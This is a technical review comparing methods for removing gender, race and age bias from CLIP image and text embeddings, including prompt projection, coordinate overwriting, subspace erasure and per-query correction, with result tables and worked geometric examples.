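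The size of the drop to 61.4 is uncertain because Chuang and colleagues report the same worst-group accuracy, average and gap (61.4, 86.4 and 25.0) for projection alone with ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, a test of recognising birds against misleading backgrounds. One of the two sets of figures is probably a copying error. The ViT-L/14 results on CelebA support the same conclusion with smaller changes. Projection alone lowered worst-group accuracy by 1.7 points, while calibration raised it 3.3 points above that of the uncorrected model.

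Accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the pairs. When the researchers calibrated with prompts that named only the gender and not the hair color, worst-group accuracy with ResNet-50 fell from 82.2% to 52.8%, far below the uncorrected model's. A developer who wants to classify hair color or occupations can list the classes in advance and write a pair for each. But the operator of an open-ended image search cannot know what users will type, and has to hope that pairs written for some concepts will work for others.

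The method runs without labels, but Chuang and colleagues chose λ = 1,000 after seeing that worst-group accuracy, which is measured with labels, rose with λ. The results were not very sensitive to this choice, since accuracy on CelebA's worst group was already 80.7% at λ = 200.

Methods that train on labeled CelebA images can do better or far worse. With ResNet-50, a contrastive adapter, a small network trained to bring images of the same class together, reached 90.0% accuracy on the worst group. An ordinary linear classifier trained on the same embeddings had the highest average accuracy in the comparison, 94.7%, but only 11.9% on the worst group. Labeled data helps the worst group only if the training method keeps the classifier from relying on the link between gender and hair color.

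### Uneven results in image search

To test image search, Chuang and colleagues ranked FairFace portraits for ten neutral queries that used the adjectives on which Berg and colleagues had trained their tokens. Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024) later tested the calibrated method on FairFace for gender and age in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*. The table gives MaxSkew in the top 1,000 results before and after correction. ViT-B/32 is a smaller version of CLIP than ViT-L/14.

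| Model | Attribute | Chuang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | Gender | 0.206 → 0.102 | 0.138 → 0.094 |
| ViT-B/32 | Race | 0.743 → 0.638 | – |
| ViT-B/32 | Age | 0.797 → 0.641 | 0.617 → 0.701 |
| ViT-L/14 | Gender | 0.206 → 0.200 | 0.185 → 0.191 |
| ViT-L/14 | Race | 0.768 → 0.461 | – |
| ViT-L/14 | Age | 0.703 → 0.662 | 0.672 → 0.564 |

All six of the original scores improved, but by very different amounts. Gender skew halved in the smaller model and barely changed in the larger one. The larger model improved more on race, with the share of top results from the largest of the seven racial groups falling from 31% to 23%. In the smaller model, that share fell from about 30% to 27%. An equal share would be 14%.

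The two teams used the same models and collection but got different starting scores, so their set-ups must differ in some way. Both found that the correction reduces gender bias in ViT-B/32 and has almost no effect on it in ViT-L/14. They disagree about age in ViT-B/32, where Zhang and colleagues found that the correction increased the skew. Zhang's team found the same in the closely related ViT-B/16, where age skew rose from 0.657 to 0.777 while gender skew fell from 0.218 to 0.161.

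Race results vary just as much between similar models. When Han and colleagues applied the method to UTKFace, which has five racial groups, MaxSkew for race fell from 0.698 to 0.317 in ViT-B/32 but rose from 0.575 to 0.604 in ViT-B/16.

Much of this unevenness probably arises because the calculation uses only text. The method therefore needs few resources, but it has no signal of whether the ranking of actual faces has become more balanced. Training on labeled faces, as Berg and colleagues and Seth and colleagues did, provides that signal. Someone who uses the prompt-based method still needs labeled faces to check whether it worked on a particular model.

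In tests by Zhang and colleagues on four sizes of CLIP, the correction also lowered accuracy on ImageNet by between 0.4 and 3.2 points. The loss was smallest in the largest model.

### Removing only the difference between groups

The prompt "A photo of a male doctor" describes a doctor and a photograph as well as a man. Lian and colleagues object that projecting out whole prompts deletes all of this content. They instead subtract one group's prompt from another's before removing anything, which cancels the shared content and leaves only the direction from one group to the other.

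The prompts for *n* groups have at most *n* − 1 independent differences, so seven racial groups give at most six directions to remove. A query with no component along any of these directions is equally similar to every group's prompt, which is how Lian and colleagues define fairness.

A two-dimensional example shows the effect. The horizontal coordinate stands for gender and the vertical one for being a doctor. Three vectors of length 1 represent "male doctor" at (0.6, 0.8), "female doctor" at (−0.6, 0.8) and the neutral query "a photo of a doctor" at (0.28, 0.96), so the query is closer to "male doctor" than to "female doctor".

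| Correction | Query after correction | Similarity to "male doctor" | Similarity to "female doctor" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.936 | 0.600 | 0.336 |
| Remove both prompts | (0, 0) | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| Remove their difference | (0, 0.96) | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0 |
| Remove part of their difference | (0.108, 0.994) | 0.860 | 0.731 | 0.129 |

The two prompts point in different directions, so their weighted sums cover the whole plane, and removing both leaves nothing. Their difference, (1.2, 0), is horizontal, so removing it deletes the query's lean and keeps all of its "doctor" content.

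The example is harsher than what Chuang and colleagues did on CelebA, where their attribute prompts name a gender but not a hair color. Prompts that name both appear only in the calibration pairs. The projection still removes whatever a class description has in common with prompts such as "a photo of a woman", which can be a large part of the description. The description of blond hair has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the female prompts, so the projection removes at least 0.85², or 72%, of its squared length.

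Much of what the projection removes may be generic content such as "a photo of a person", which does not help distinguish blond from dark hair, so 72% does not measure the damage. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) states that projection does harm when information about the attribute overlaps with information that the task needs.

The calibration matrix already works with differences. Without the initial projection and with λ = 1,000, it would turn the example's query into roughly (0.0002, 0.96), which is almost the same result as removing the difference. Chuang and colleagues found that calibration alone performed well on CelebA but not on Waterbirds, and they left out the projection when applying the method to image generation. Lian and colleagues' objection therefore applies much more to the projection than to the calibration.

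### How much of the difference to remove

Lian and colleagues also argue against removing the whole difference, because every change to an embedding moves it away from its original meaning. They split the embedding into an attribute part, which lies along the differences between groups, and a content part, which is perpendicular to those differences. The embedding has length 1, so the lengths of the two parts, *s* and *c*, satisfy *s*² + *c*² = 1. The corrected embedding also has length 1 and keeps an attribute part of length α, between 0 (complete removal) and *s* (no change).

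Two losses pull α in opposite directions. The leakage is α itself. The utility loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the corrected and original embeddings:

$$V(\alpha)=1-\alpha s-\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,c$$

Lian and colleagues avoid tuning the balance between the two losses for each task by choosing the α that minimizes the worst-case loss over all possible weightings. For any α, the worst weighting puts all the weight on the larger loss, so the best α is the one at which the two losses are equal.

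That answer depends on the scale of each loss. In the example, leakage can range from 0 to 0.28 but utility loss only from 0 to 0.04. Equating the raw losses, as the main text of the paper suggests, would give α = 0.03, which is nearly complete removal. The proof in the appendix first divides each loss by its maximum, so that both range from 0 to 1, and solves

$$\frac{\alpha}{s}=\frac{V(\alpha)}{1-c}$$

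The solution, with $E=s+(1-c)/s$, is

$$\alpha^{*}=\frac{E-c\sqrt{E^2-s^2}}{E^2+c^2}$$

For *s* = 0.28 and *c* = 0.96, *E* is 0.423 and α* is 0.108. The corrected query is (0.108, 0.994), and the gap between its similarities to "male doctor" and "female doctor" falls from 0.336 to 0.129. The corrected query keeps 38.5% of the original lean and loses 38.5% as much utility as complete removal would.

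Whatever the query, the method leaves between 38% and 50% of a text's original gap in similarity to the group prompts. The share is 38% for a query with a very small lean and rises towards 50% as the attribute part makes up more of the embedding. Lian and colleagues call the result Pareto-optimal, which means that no other embedding has less leakage without more utility loss. The same is true of every α from 0 to *s*, including complete removal. Their choice of α assumes that losing all balance is as bad as losing all utility. An operator who cares more about balance could reasonably choose a smaller α.

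Partial removal has an advantage for queries that specify a gender. Removing the difference completely would move both "male doctor" and "female doctor" to (0, 1) after rescaling, so both searches would return the same results. The partial formula moves "male doctor" to (0.239, 0.971) and "female doctor" to (−0.239, 0.971), so each still points partly towards its own gender, though less than before.

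The method comes with a mathematical guarantee. If the corrections to an image and a text have utility losses $V_I$ and $V_T$, the similarity between that image and that text changes by at most

$$\sqrt{2V_I}+\sqrt{2V_T}$$

In the example, the query's utility loss is 0.0154. If an image had the same loss, its similarity to the query could change by up to 0.35, compared with 0.57 under complete removal. Both limits are larger than the 0.336 gap that the correction was meant to reduce, so the guarantee rules out only severe damage. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee applies to the geometry of the embeddings and not directly to classification or search accuracy. In their tests, though, recall on Flickr30K fell by less than a point.

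A direction found from a single prompt relies on a narrow description of the group. Lian and colleagues ask a language model, GPT-5, to insert the group into the user's query and then rephrase the result, for example as "a photo of a man doctor" or "a photo of a masculine doctor". They average the embeddings of these prompts and rescale the average to length 1 to represent the group. On Flickr30K, this reduced gender MaxSkew from 0.203 to 0.118, compared with 0.134 for the plain group prompt alone and 0.141 for the rephrasings alone. Replacing GPT-5 with either of two other language models made almost no difference. The language model writes new group prompts for each query, so no one has to choose calibration pairs in advance, but the model must be available at the time of the search.

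### Correcting the text, the images or both

Chuang and colleagues correct only the text and report that this is enough. This makes geometric sense if the gender direction is removed completely. The query's gender coordinate is then 0, so its product with the image's gender coordinate is also 0, and gender adds nothing to their similarity, however large the image's coordinate is. Removing the same direction from the images too would affect the similarity only by changing the lengths of the image vectors.

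Partial removal behaves differently from full removal. In the two-dimensional example, suppose a photograph of a male doctor is at (0.28, 0.96) and one of a female doctor is at (−0.28, 0.96). With the original query, the man's photograph scores 0.157 higher than the woman's. Applying the partial formula to the query alone reduces this gap to 0.060, and applying it to the photographs as well reduces it to 0.023. The geometry therefore predicts that correcting only the text should work as well as correcting only the images, and that correcting both should work much better.

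Lian and colleagues tested this with ViT-L/14. They measured gender MaxSkew in searches of Flickr30K. On CelebA, they measured the equal-opportunity gap between four groups defined by gender and age, using whichever of the two hair-color classes had the larger gap.

| Embeddings corrected | Flickr30K, gender MaxSkew | CelebA, gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.203 | 45.0 |
| Text only | 0.133 | 41.1 |
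| Images only | 0.134 | 41.7 |
| Both | 0.118 | 40.1 |

On Flickr30K, correcting the text or the images worked equally well, and correcting both worked slightly better. The over-represented gender exceeded its expected share by 23% before correction, by 14% after correcting either side and by 13% after correcting both. The example cannot predict these numbers exactly, because MaxSkew need not shrink in proportion to a gap in similarity. But a likely reason that correcting both sides added so little is that much of the remaining skew lies outside the directions found with prompts, perhaps in cues such as clothing or setting. On CelebA, correcting both sides still left a gap of 40 points.

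Zhang and colleagues also applied standard association tests to CLIP's two encoders separately and found different biases in the text and image embeddings. The image embeddings linked men with careers and women with family, and this association was statistically significant. In the text embeddings, the significant associations involved race, or linked gender with science. The science association was the reverse of the usual stereotype, linking women with science and men with the liberal arts. The image embeddings showed no significant association between gender and science. A direction computed from text can therefore miss a bias that is only in the image embeddings.

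Zhang and colleagues conclude that correcting only the text or only the image embeddings pulls the two out of alignment, which would explain the lost accuracy on ImageNet. They train a small module that estimates the biased part of each text and image embedding, makes the two parts similar, and subtracts them. With ViT-B/16 on FairFace, the module reduced MaxSkew for race from 0.528 to 0.353, but only to 0.492 without the step that makes the biased parts similar. The step mattered less for gender, where MaxSkew fell from 0.218 to 0.080 with it and to 0.095 without it. With the step included, ImageNet accuracy dropped by less than 0.3 points for both attributes. These results support coordinating the two corrections, but they do not isolate the effect of correcting only one side, because the text-only method in the comparison, by Chuang and colleagues, differs in many other ways.

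In *Freeze and Reveal*, Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025) used the same method to retrain only the text encoder, only the image encoder, or both, on celebrity photographs that contradict gender stereotypes. They tested the models on VisoGender, in which a model has to identify the gender of people photographed at work. The gender gap is the difference in accuracy between men and women, in percentage points. Besides CLIP, they tested PaliGemma 2, a Google model that generates text about images.

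| Part retrained | CLIP, one person in the picture | CLIP, two people | PaliGemma 2, one person | PaliGemma 2, two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 30 | 33 | 45 |
| Text | 5 | 17 | 1 | 7 |
| Images | 0 | 8 | 3 | 18 |
| Both | 0 | 7 | 1 | 10 |

(CLIP's starting gap of 30 points may be too high, since the separate accuracies that the researchers print for men and women differ by only 24.)

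Kavuri and colleagues conclude that the image encoder is the more biased part of CLIP, while the text component is more biased in PaliGemma 2. The CLIP result differs from the even split that Lian and colleagues found. The differences between components may partly reflect how much each can learn from retraining, not only how biased it was. Kavuri and colleagues note that PaliGemma 2's text component has about five times as many parameters as its image encoder.

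A small gap can also be misleading if accuracy has fallen. Retraining PaliGemma 2's image encoder cut the one-person gap to 3 points but lowered average accuracy from 63% to 40%, so the model recognised men and women almost equally badly. Another technique, which subtracts the changes that training on stereotypical examples makes to a model, reduced CLIP's accuracy on two-person pictures to as low as 6%.

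VisoGender also measures a different outcome from the one projection is meant to produce. A model scores well on it by recognising men and women equally accurately, which requires information about gender. Deleting the gender direction from the embeddings would make that recognition harder for both groups, even if it balanced the results for "a photo of a smart person". The study by Kavuri and colleagues is therefore good evidence that the best place to intervene differs between models, but only indirect evidence about which embeddings to project when the goal is balanced search results.

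## Overwriting coordinates or removing a whole subspace

Directions computed from prompts can miss bias that is present only in the images. Labeled photographs offer a more direct way to find the parts of an embedding that carry gender, race or age. The simplest methods use them to choose which coordinates, the individual numbers that make up an embedding, to delete or overwrite. A later method removes whole directions, each of which can combine all the coordinates. It erases far more information, but in published tests it has changed search and classification results only slightly more.

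### Deleting the most informative coordinates

Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, introduced CLIP-clip. For each coordinate $V_i$ of the image embedding, they estimate the mutual information with the gender label *G*:

$$I(V_i;G)=\sum_g P(g)\int p(v\mid g)\,\ln\frac{p(v\mid g)}{p(v)}\,dv$$

This score is 0 if the coordinate has the same distribution for every gender label, and it grows as the coordinate's value reveals more about gender. CLIP-clip deletes the 100 highest-scoring coordinates, about a fifth of the total, from both image and text embeddings, then computes cosine similarity from the rest.

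The researchers searched Flickr30K and COCO with captions in which they had replaced words such as "man" with "person". Among the top ten results on Flickr30K that showed only men or only women, the men's share fell from about 68% to 65%. The right photograph appeared in the top ten for 91.3% of captions, down from 93.6%. Deleting many more coordinates made the search much less accurate. On COCO, the right photograph came first for 46% of captions with 100 coordinates deleted, but only 11% with 400 deleted.

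Wang and colleagues also compared CLIP's similarity scores for men and women in Google image results for 100 occupations. CLIP-clip reduced the average difference by 42%, although the difference grew for doctors and police officers.

Scoring coordinates one at a time can miss information about gender, because two coordinates that each reveal little about it may reveal it clearly together. There is also no strong reason to expect this information to be concentrated in a few coordinates. Rotating all of CLIP's image and text embeddings in the same way would preserve every cosine similarity but spread the content of each coordinate over many others.

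### Overwriting coordinates with neutral values

SFID (Selective Feature Imputation for Debiasing) chooses coordinates differently and overwrites them instead of deleting them. Jung, Jang and Wang introduced it in *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks*. They first train a random forest to predict gender from the embeddings of 20,000 FairFace images. A random forest is a large set of decision trees, each of which sorts images by a series of tests, such as whether a certain coordinate exceeds 0.03, so it can use coordinates in combination. SFID selects the 50 coordinates whose tests contribute most to separating men from women.

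Deleting the selected coordinates would make the embedding too short for a captioning model that expects 512 numbers. SFID therefore replaces each one with a neutral value. It takes another 10,000 faces, keeps those on which the forest is at most 70% confident, and averages each selected coordinate over them. The same 50 averages then replace the selected coordinates in every image's embedding. The procedure takes about a minute for CLIP's image encoder. For the text encoder, SFID repeats it with short biographies labeled by gender.

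The choice of replacement values affects the results, as the researchers found when they compared the averages with zeros and random noise on XVLM, another model that matches images with texts. Noise lowered accuracy on FACET's occupations from 55.7% to 42.9%, while zeros lowered it to 54.7% and the averages to 53.7%. The averages reduced gender skew in image search the most, from 0.446 to 0.041, while zeros reduced it to 0.223. But the reduction was much smaller in the main experiment, where XVLM's skew over ten subsets of images fell only from 0.236 to 0.203.

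The researchers also trained the forest on FairFace's seven racial groups and tested the correction on three skin-tone groups in FACET. With the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, the average gap between groups hardly changed, from 13.5 to 13.3 points, but the gap in the worst occupation fell from 44.6 to 32.7. With the other two models, the worst gap fell by only 1.3 and 2.3 points.

### Testing the assumptions behind SFID

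In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues argue that SFID relies on three assumptions: that different attributes occupy different coordinates, that an attribute occupies the same coordinates in every dataset, and that most of the information about an attribute is in the top-ranked coordinates. They tested these assumptions with ViT-B/32, whose embeddings have 512 coordinates. They used the top 100 coordinates, the default in SFID's published code, instead of the 50 in the SFID paper.

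For the first two assumptions, Zhao and colleagues counted how many coordinates appear in more than one top-100 list. Two random selections of *m* coordinates out of *D* share *m*²/*D* on average, which is 19.5 here. They apply this baseline only to the comparison between datasets, but it is just as relevant to the comparisons between attributes.

| Top-100 lists compared | Shared coordinates | Expected by chance |
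|---|---|---|
| Gender and race, FairFace | 37 | 19.5 |
| Age and gender, FairFace | 31 | 19.5 |
| Age and race, FairFace | 20 | 19.5 |
| Age, gender and race, FairFace | 11 | 3.8 |
| Gender in FairFace and gender in FACET | 40 | 19.5 |

Age and race share no more coordinates than chance would produce, although the researchers describe the overlap between attributes as severe. Gender shares more coordinates with race and with age than chance can easily explain. Because there is some overlap, the first assumption, that attributes use strictly separate coordinates, is false if taken literally.

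The overlap also did little measurable harm. Overwriting the 100 gender coordinates lowered a linear probe's accuracy from 71.4% to 71.3% for race and from 60.2% to 59.9% for age.

FairFace and FACET share 40 of their 100 gender coordinates, twice the chance level, and 24 of the top 50, about five times the chance level. The 60 coordinates that differ could still weaken a correction fitted on one dataset and used on the other. Some of the mismatch may come from the ranking method. If several coordinates carry the same information, a random forest can rank one of them higher on one sample and another higher on the next. Comparing two forests trained on separate halves of FairFace would show how much this contributes, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

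The evidence against the third assumption is much stronger. After SFID, a newly trained probe identified gender with 94.0% accuracy, compared with 94.7% before. Applying SFID to race and age instead lowered probe accuracy for each by about 0.6 points.

A simple model shows why overwriting a fifth of the coordinates can have so little effect. Suppose gender shifts all 512 coordinates by the same small amount, and each coordinate varies independently for other reasons. If a probe adds up the evidence from *n* coordinates, the separation between men and women grows in proportion to √*n*. Losing 100 coordinates would reduce that separation by only 10% and lower accuracy from 94.7% to about 92.6%. The measured drop was even smaller, so the remaining coordinates must largely duplicate what SFID overwrote.

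This result appears to contradict Jung and colleagues, who state that classification accuracy for the attribute becomes very low after SFID. However, their illustration shows only the two most important coordinates. SFID sets these to the same values for every image, so a classifier cannot predict the attribute from them alone. A probe that uses the whole embedding still has hundreds of informative coordinates.

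### Removing directions with repeated classifiers

Zhao and colleagues propose SPD (Subspace Projection Debiasing) as a replacement. It finds directions with iterative null-space projection, a technique that Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out* for language models. The procedure repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the embeddings.
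2. Take the direction, or directions, along which the classifier separates the groups.
3. Delete the part of every embedding that lies along them, and return to the first step with the altered embeddings.

Each new classifier has to find evidence that the earlier ones did not use. The directions together span the subspace to remove. SPD then adds back a neutral value along these directions, which it takes from the average embedding $\bar x$ of images that a random forest finds hard to classify, as in SFID. If the rows of *U* are the directions, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others, an embedding *x* becomes

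$$x''=x-U^{T}U\,(x-\bar x)$$

Removing a subspace gives all images the same value along every removed direction. SFID's overwriting is the special case in which each removed direction is a single coordinate. Adding the neutral value back raised accuracy on FACET by 0.3 to 1.3 points across three models and left the gender gap almost unchanged.

The table shows how accurately a linear probe could still identify each attribute in FairFace after SPD, in percent.

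| Attribute removed | Directions | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.7 | 71.4 | 60.2 |
| Gender | 5 | 67.7 | 71.5 | 60.1 |
| Gender | 10 | 59.3 | 71.5 | 59.8 |
| Race | 5 | 94.7 | 27.5 | 59.9 |
| Race | 10 | 68.3 | 19.1 | 47.5 |
| Age | 5 | 94.0 | 69.6 | 30.0 |
| Age | 10 | 55.5 | 30.8 | 29.6 |

Using five directions removes much of the target attribute and leaves the other two almost intact. The researchers use this setting in their search and classification tests. Probe accuracy for gender was still 67.7% at this setting, where guessing gives 50%, although their presentation slides describe probe accuracy as approaching random chance. The remaining information on age is harder to judge because FairFace's age groups are uneven. Guessing at random among the nine groups gives 11%, but always naming the largest group would score well above that.

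Removing ten directions can seriously damage information about other attributes, but only when the target is race or age. Removing ten for age even hid gender better than removing ten for gender did. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the later directions are more entangled with other attributes. Another possible reason is that ten is the number of rounds of the procedure, not of single directions. A classifier for nine age groups has nine sets of weights, so ten rounds could remove up to 90 of the 512 dimensions, while ten rounds for gender would remove only ten.

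### Why one direction can be enough

Removing one direction with SPD only lowered the probe's accuracy for gender from 94.7% to 92.9%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that information about an attribute is spread over several directions, but that conclusion depends on how they find the directions.

*LEACE* (2023), which introduced a method of the same name for erasing a concept from embeddings, proves that no linear classifier can predict the group better than by ignoring the embedding exactly when every group has the same average embedding. For two genders, a single projection that removes the direction between the two averages achieves this on the data used to fit it. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that one such projection on word embeddings made gender unreadable to a linear classifier, while the iterative method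 needed 10 to 15 rounds. Seven racial groups need six projections, as with the differences between group prompts.

A classifier's direction can differ from the line between the averages. Suppose that an embedding has two coordinates, that *g* is +1 for men and −1 for women, and that *n* is the lighting, which varies equally for both:

$$x=(g+n,\;n)$$

The best classifier subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which cancels the lighting and leaves *g*. Deleting that direction turns the embedding into (*g*/2 + *n*, *g*/2 + *n*), which still contains gender. The group averages, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), differ only in the first coordinate, and deleting that coordinate leaves only the lighting.

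Extra rounds also remove unrelated content. In an experiment on erasing parts of speech from a language model, *LEACE* reports that 20 rounds of the iterative method removed 360 dimensions without fully hiding the concept, while the LEACE method hid it by removing 17 dimensions. Zhao and colleagues did not compare SPD with either single-step method, so their results don't show that repeated classifiers are the best way to remove gender from CLIP.

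Equal averages protect only against linear classifiers. Ravfogel and colleagues found that a small neural network could still identify the gender association of words with 85.0% accuracy after 35 rounds, and Haghighatkhah and colleagues measured 81.6% after their single projection. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reported 96.3% after LEACE. SPD's tests used only linear probes, so more gender information may remain than they detected.

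### A large difference in readability, a small one in results

If hidden gender information were the cause of the biased output, SPD should produce much fairer results than SFID. Zhao and colleagues tested both methods on occupations in FACET and on searches of 1,000 Flickr30K photographs with gender-neutral captions. The table gives means and standard deviations for gender.

| Model | Correction | FACET accuracy (%) | FACET gender gap (points) | Flickr30K skew, top 100 |
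|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | None | 52.2 | 11.60 ± 0.93 | 0.172 ± 0.099 |
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP-clip | 51.6 | 10.80 ± 0.80 | 0.092 ± 0.093 |
| ViT-B/32 | SFID | 52.1 | 10.15 ± 0.85 | 0.074 ± 0.062 |
| ViT-B/32 | SPD | 51.3 | 9.94 ± 0.76 | 0.070 ± 0.057 |
| ResNet-50 | None | 51.9 | 11.08 ± 0.90 | 0.188 ± 0.094 |
| ResNet-50 | SFID | 50.9 | 9.63 ± 0.86 | 0.141 ± 0.096 |
| ResNet-50 | SPD | 51.4 | 9.55 ± 0.81 | 0.118 ± 0.083 |
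| XVLM | None | 55.7 | 11.72 ± 0.72 | 0.236 ± 0.143 |
| XVLM | SFID | 53.7 | 9.91 ± 0.92 | 0.203 ± 0.123 |
| XVLM | SPD | 54.3 | 9.85 ± 0.84 | 0.186 ± 0.122 |

With ViT-B/32, SPD's gap on FACET was 0.21 points smaller than SFID's, well within the reported deviations. Even the 1.66-point improvement over the uncorrected model is less than two standard deviations. The improvement appears in all three models, which makes it more credible, but all three were tested on the same images. The abstract reports an average improvement of 18.5% across four fairness metrics, while the gap on FACET was at most about 2% smaller with SPD than with SFID.

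In search, the over-represented gender exceeded its expected share by about 19% with the uncorrected ViT-B/32. SFID reduced the excess to 8% and SPD reduced it to 7%. The deviations are again much larger than the difference between the two methods.

The SFID and CLIP-clip results in this comparison match those in the original SFID paper to the last digit, including the deviations, so they probably come from that paper and not from a new run. If so, they show the effect of overwriting 50 coordinates, while the probe tested 100. Overwriting only 50 would presumably leave gender at least as readable as the probe found it, at 94.0%.

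The FACET score cannot be a demographic-parity gap, although both papers call it one. For each gender, the shares of the 52 predicted occupations add up to 100%, so the average difference per occupation cannot exceed 200/52, or 3.8 points. A gap of 11 points makes sense only as an equal-opportunity gap, which is the difference in how often the model recognises men and women who have the occupation. The text of the SFID paper also describes a difference in recall.

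Gender readability and search skew also did not always fall together when Zhao and colleagues varied the number of directions removed. With ResNet-50, removing one direction cut skew from 0.188 to 0.161, and removing five cut it to 0.118. Removing ten left skew almost unchanged at 0.117 and made search slightly worse, with the right photograph ranked first for 55.3% of captions instead of 57.0%. In the probe test, which used ViT-B/32, going from five directions to ten lowered gender readability from 67.7% to 59.3%.

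### Why erasure does not guarantee fair output

A probe can use every direction of the embedding to detect gender, whereas a search uses only the direction of the query. As the previous section showed, gender adds nothing to the similarity scores if the query has no component along the gender direction, even when gender is easy to read from the images. SFID can therefore balance many searches while leaving gender readable, especially as it also corrects the query. Complete linear erasure makes the average image embeddings of men and women equal, so their average scores are equal for every query if we ignore the rescaling of lengths. But groups with equal averages can still rank differently, as in the earlier example of points on a line.

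Classification adds another problem, because the model chooses the class with the highest score from among many classes (FACET has 52). Suppose women's embeddings lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and men's at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), in equal numbers. Both averages are (0, 0), and no straight line separates the genders. But a classifier with four classes, one for each corner, still reveals gender perfectly through its choice of class. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) proves that the labels from a classifier with many classes can reveal an attribute in this way after linear erasure.

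Erasure over a whole population can create differences within an occupation. Suppose that 60% of the women and 20% of the men in a collection are nurses, and that a "nurse" score is 1 point higher, on average, for nurses than for other people of the same gender. If the score depended only on occupation, women would average 0.4 points more than men. Linear erasure requires equal averages, so men must score 0.4 points higher than women in the same occupation, and the correction would favour male nurses over female nurses.

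He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove the general conflict for a two-class task. If the task and the attribute are associated, an embedding can hide the attribute from linear classifiers both in the whole population and within each class only if it also loses its linear information about the task. They applied LEACE to four image encoders, including CLIP's ViT-B/32, and tested 85 pairs of CelebA attributes. Information about the erased attribute remained readable within classes in all four encoders. The more strongly the two attributes were associated, the more the whole-population results differed from the within-class results. This matters for the FACET results because an equal-opportunity gap compares men and women within the same occupation.

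He et al. propose erasing the attribute separately within each class, which requires labels for both the class and the attribute. This is practical for a fixed classification task, but an open-ended image search has no fixed list of classes. FairFace, the dataset SPD uses to find its directions in images, has no occupation labels.

Bias can also return if a developer trains a new classifier on the erased embeddings. In *LEACE*, a classifier predicted people's professions from their biographies. Erasing gender cut the difference in recognition rates between men and women from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Retraining the classifier on the erased embeddings raised accuracy to 78.1% but increased the difference to 0.158.

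Ravfogel and colleagues had obtained a better result on similar data, even with a retrained classifier. The difference fell from 0.184 to 0.095, but accuracy dropped from 80.9% to 75.2%. They used 300 rounds and trained each round's gender classifier on people from a single profession, which targets the gender information that remains within professions. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which of these choices helped. Ravfogel and colleagues caution that their method may correlate with fairness measures such as demographic parity but is not designed to ensure them.

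## Corrections fitted to each query, and bias that moves to other concepts

SPD and the projection of Chuang and colleagues each delete a fixed set of gender directions from every embedding they correct. The idea of a single gender direction comes from research on word embeddings. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker* (2016) compared ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", and found that one direction explained most of the variation in their differences. Those embeddings gave each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019) found two main gender components in ELMo, a language model whose embeddings depend on the sentence. One seemed to represent the gender in the context, and the other the gender associated with the occupation.

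CLIP also embeds whole sentences, so the change from "male nurse" to "female nurse" may not point in the same direction as the change from "male pilot" to "female pilot". Queries do differ in how close they are to their male and female versions. *Bias Begets Bias* (2024) measured a cosine similarity in CLIP of 0.971 between "firefighter" and its male version, and 0.919 between "firefighter" and its female version. For "nurse", the figures were 0.951 for the male version and 0.973 for the female. These numbers don't prove that the directions differ, because two queries can lean toward opposite genders along the same line. A better test is whether a correction fitted to each query outperforms a fixed one.

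### How BEND-VLM corrects a query

Gerych, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *BendVLM*, proposed such a correction for searches where the operator cannot list the queries in advance. Their method, BEND-VLM, changes only the text embedding, in four steps:

1. A small language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, rewrites "a picture of a nurse" as "a picture of a male nurse" and "a picture of a female nurse".
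2. The method subtracts the query's embedding from that of each version. It then projects the query away from these differences and from general prompts such as "a picture of a man". The result, *z'*, is equally similar to "male nurse" and "female nurse".
3. From a reference collection with gender labels, it selects the 100 men and 100 women whose photographs lie closest to *z'*.
4. It moves *z'* as little as possible until its average similarity to the two sets of photographs is the same.

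The last two steps are there because equal similarity to two sentences does not ensure equal similarity to photographs. The goal is for "nurse" to match photographs of male and female nurses equally well on average. This condition applies within one occupation, so it avoids the gender differences among nurses that erasure over a whole population can create.

For two groups, step 4 has an exact solution. If *d* is the difference between the average embeddings of the two sets of photographs, the published formula simplifies to

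$$z^{*}\propto z'-\frac{d\cdot z'}{\lVert d\rVert^{2}}\,d$$

followed by rescaling to length 1. Step 4 is therefore another projection, along a single direction that comes from images close to the query. With more than two groups, a numerical solver finds the answer.

The reference collection has no occupation labels, so the method has to treat the images closest to the query as images of nurses. In a collection of cropped faces, the 100 closest women may just be those whose faces CLIP associates with nursing.

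Each new query requires a call to the language model and a search of the labeled reference images. Simple text rules could replace the language model, and Gerych and colleagues suggest that CLIP could predict missing labels, although its errors would then affect the correction. As with a fixed projection, the operator has to exempt queries that specify a gender. Han and colleagues' method includes a related step that determines whether to correct each query.

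### BEND-VLM's results for gender and race

The researchers used half of each face collection as reference images and searched the other half using 25 negative descriptions, such as "a photo of a delinquent". The table shows MaxSkew, where each group's expected share is its share of the collection. "Fixed" is the uncalibrated projection of Chuang and colleagues.

| Attribute and collection | ViT-B/16, original | Fixed | BEND-VLM | ViT-L/14, original | Fixed | BEND-VLM |
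|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, FairFace | 0.338 | 0.520 | 0.080 | 0.300 | 0.155 | 0.086 |
| Gender, UTKFace | 0.308 | 0.384 | 0.097 | 0.166 | 0.200 | 0.067 |
| Gender, CelebA | 0.749 | 0.284 | 0.139 | 0.702 | 0.291 | 0.217 |
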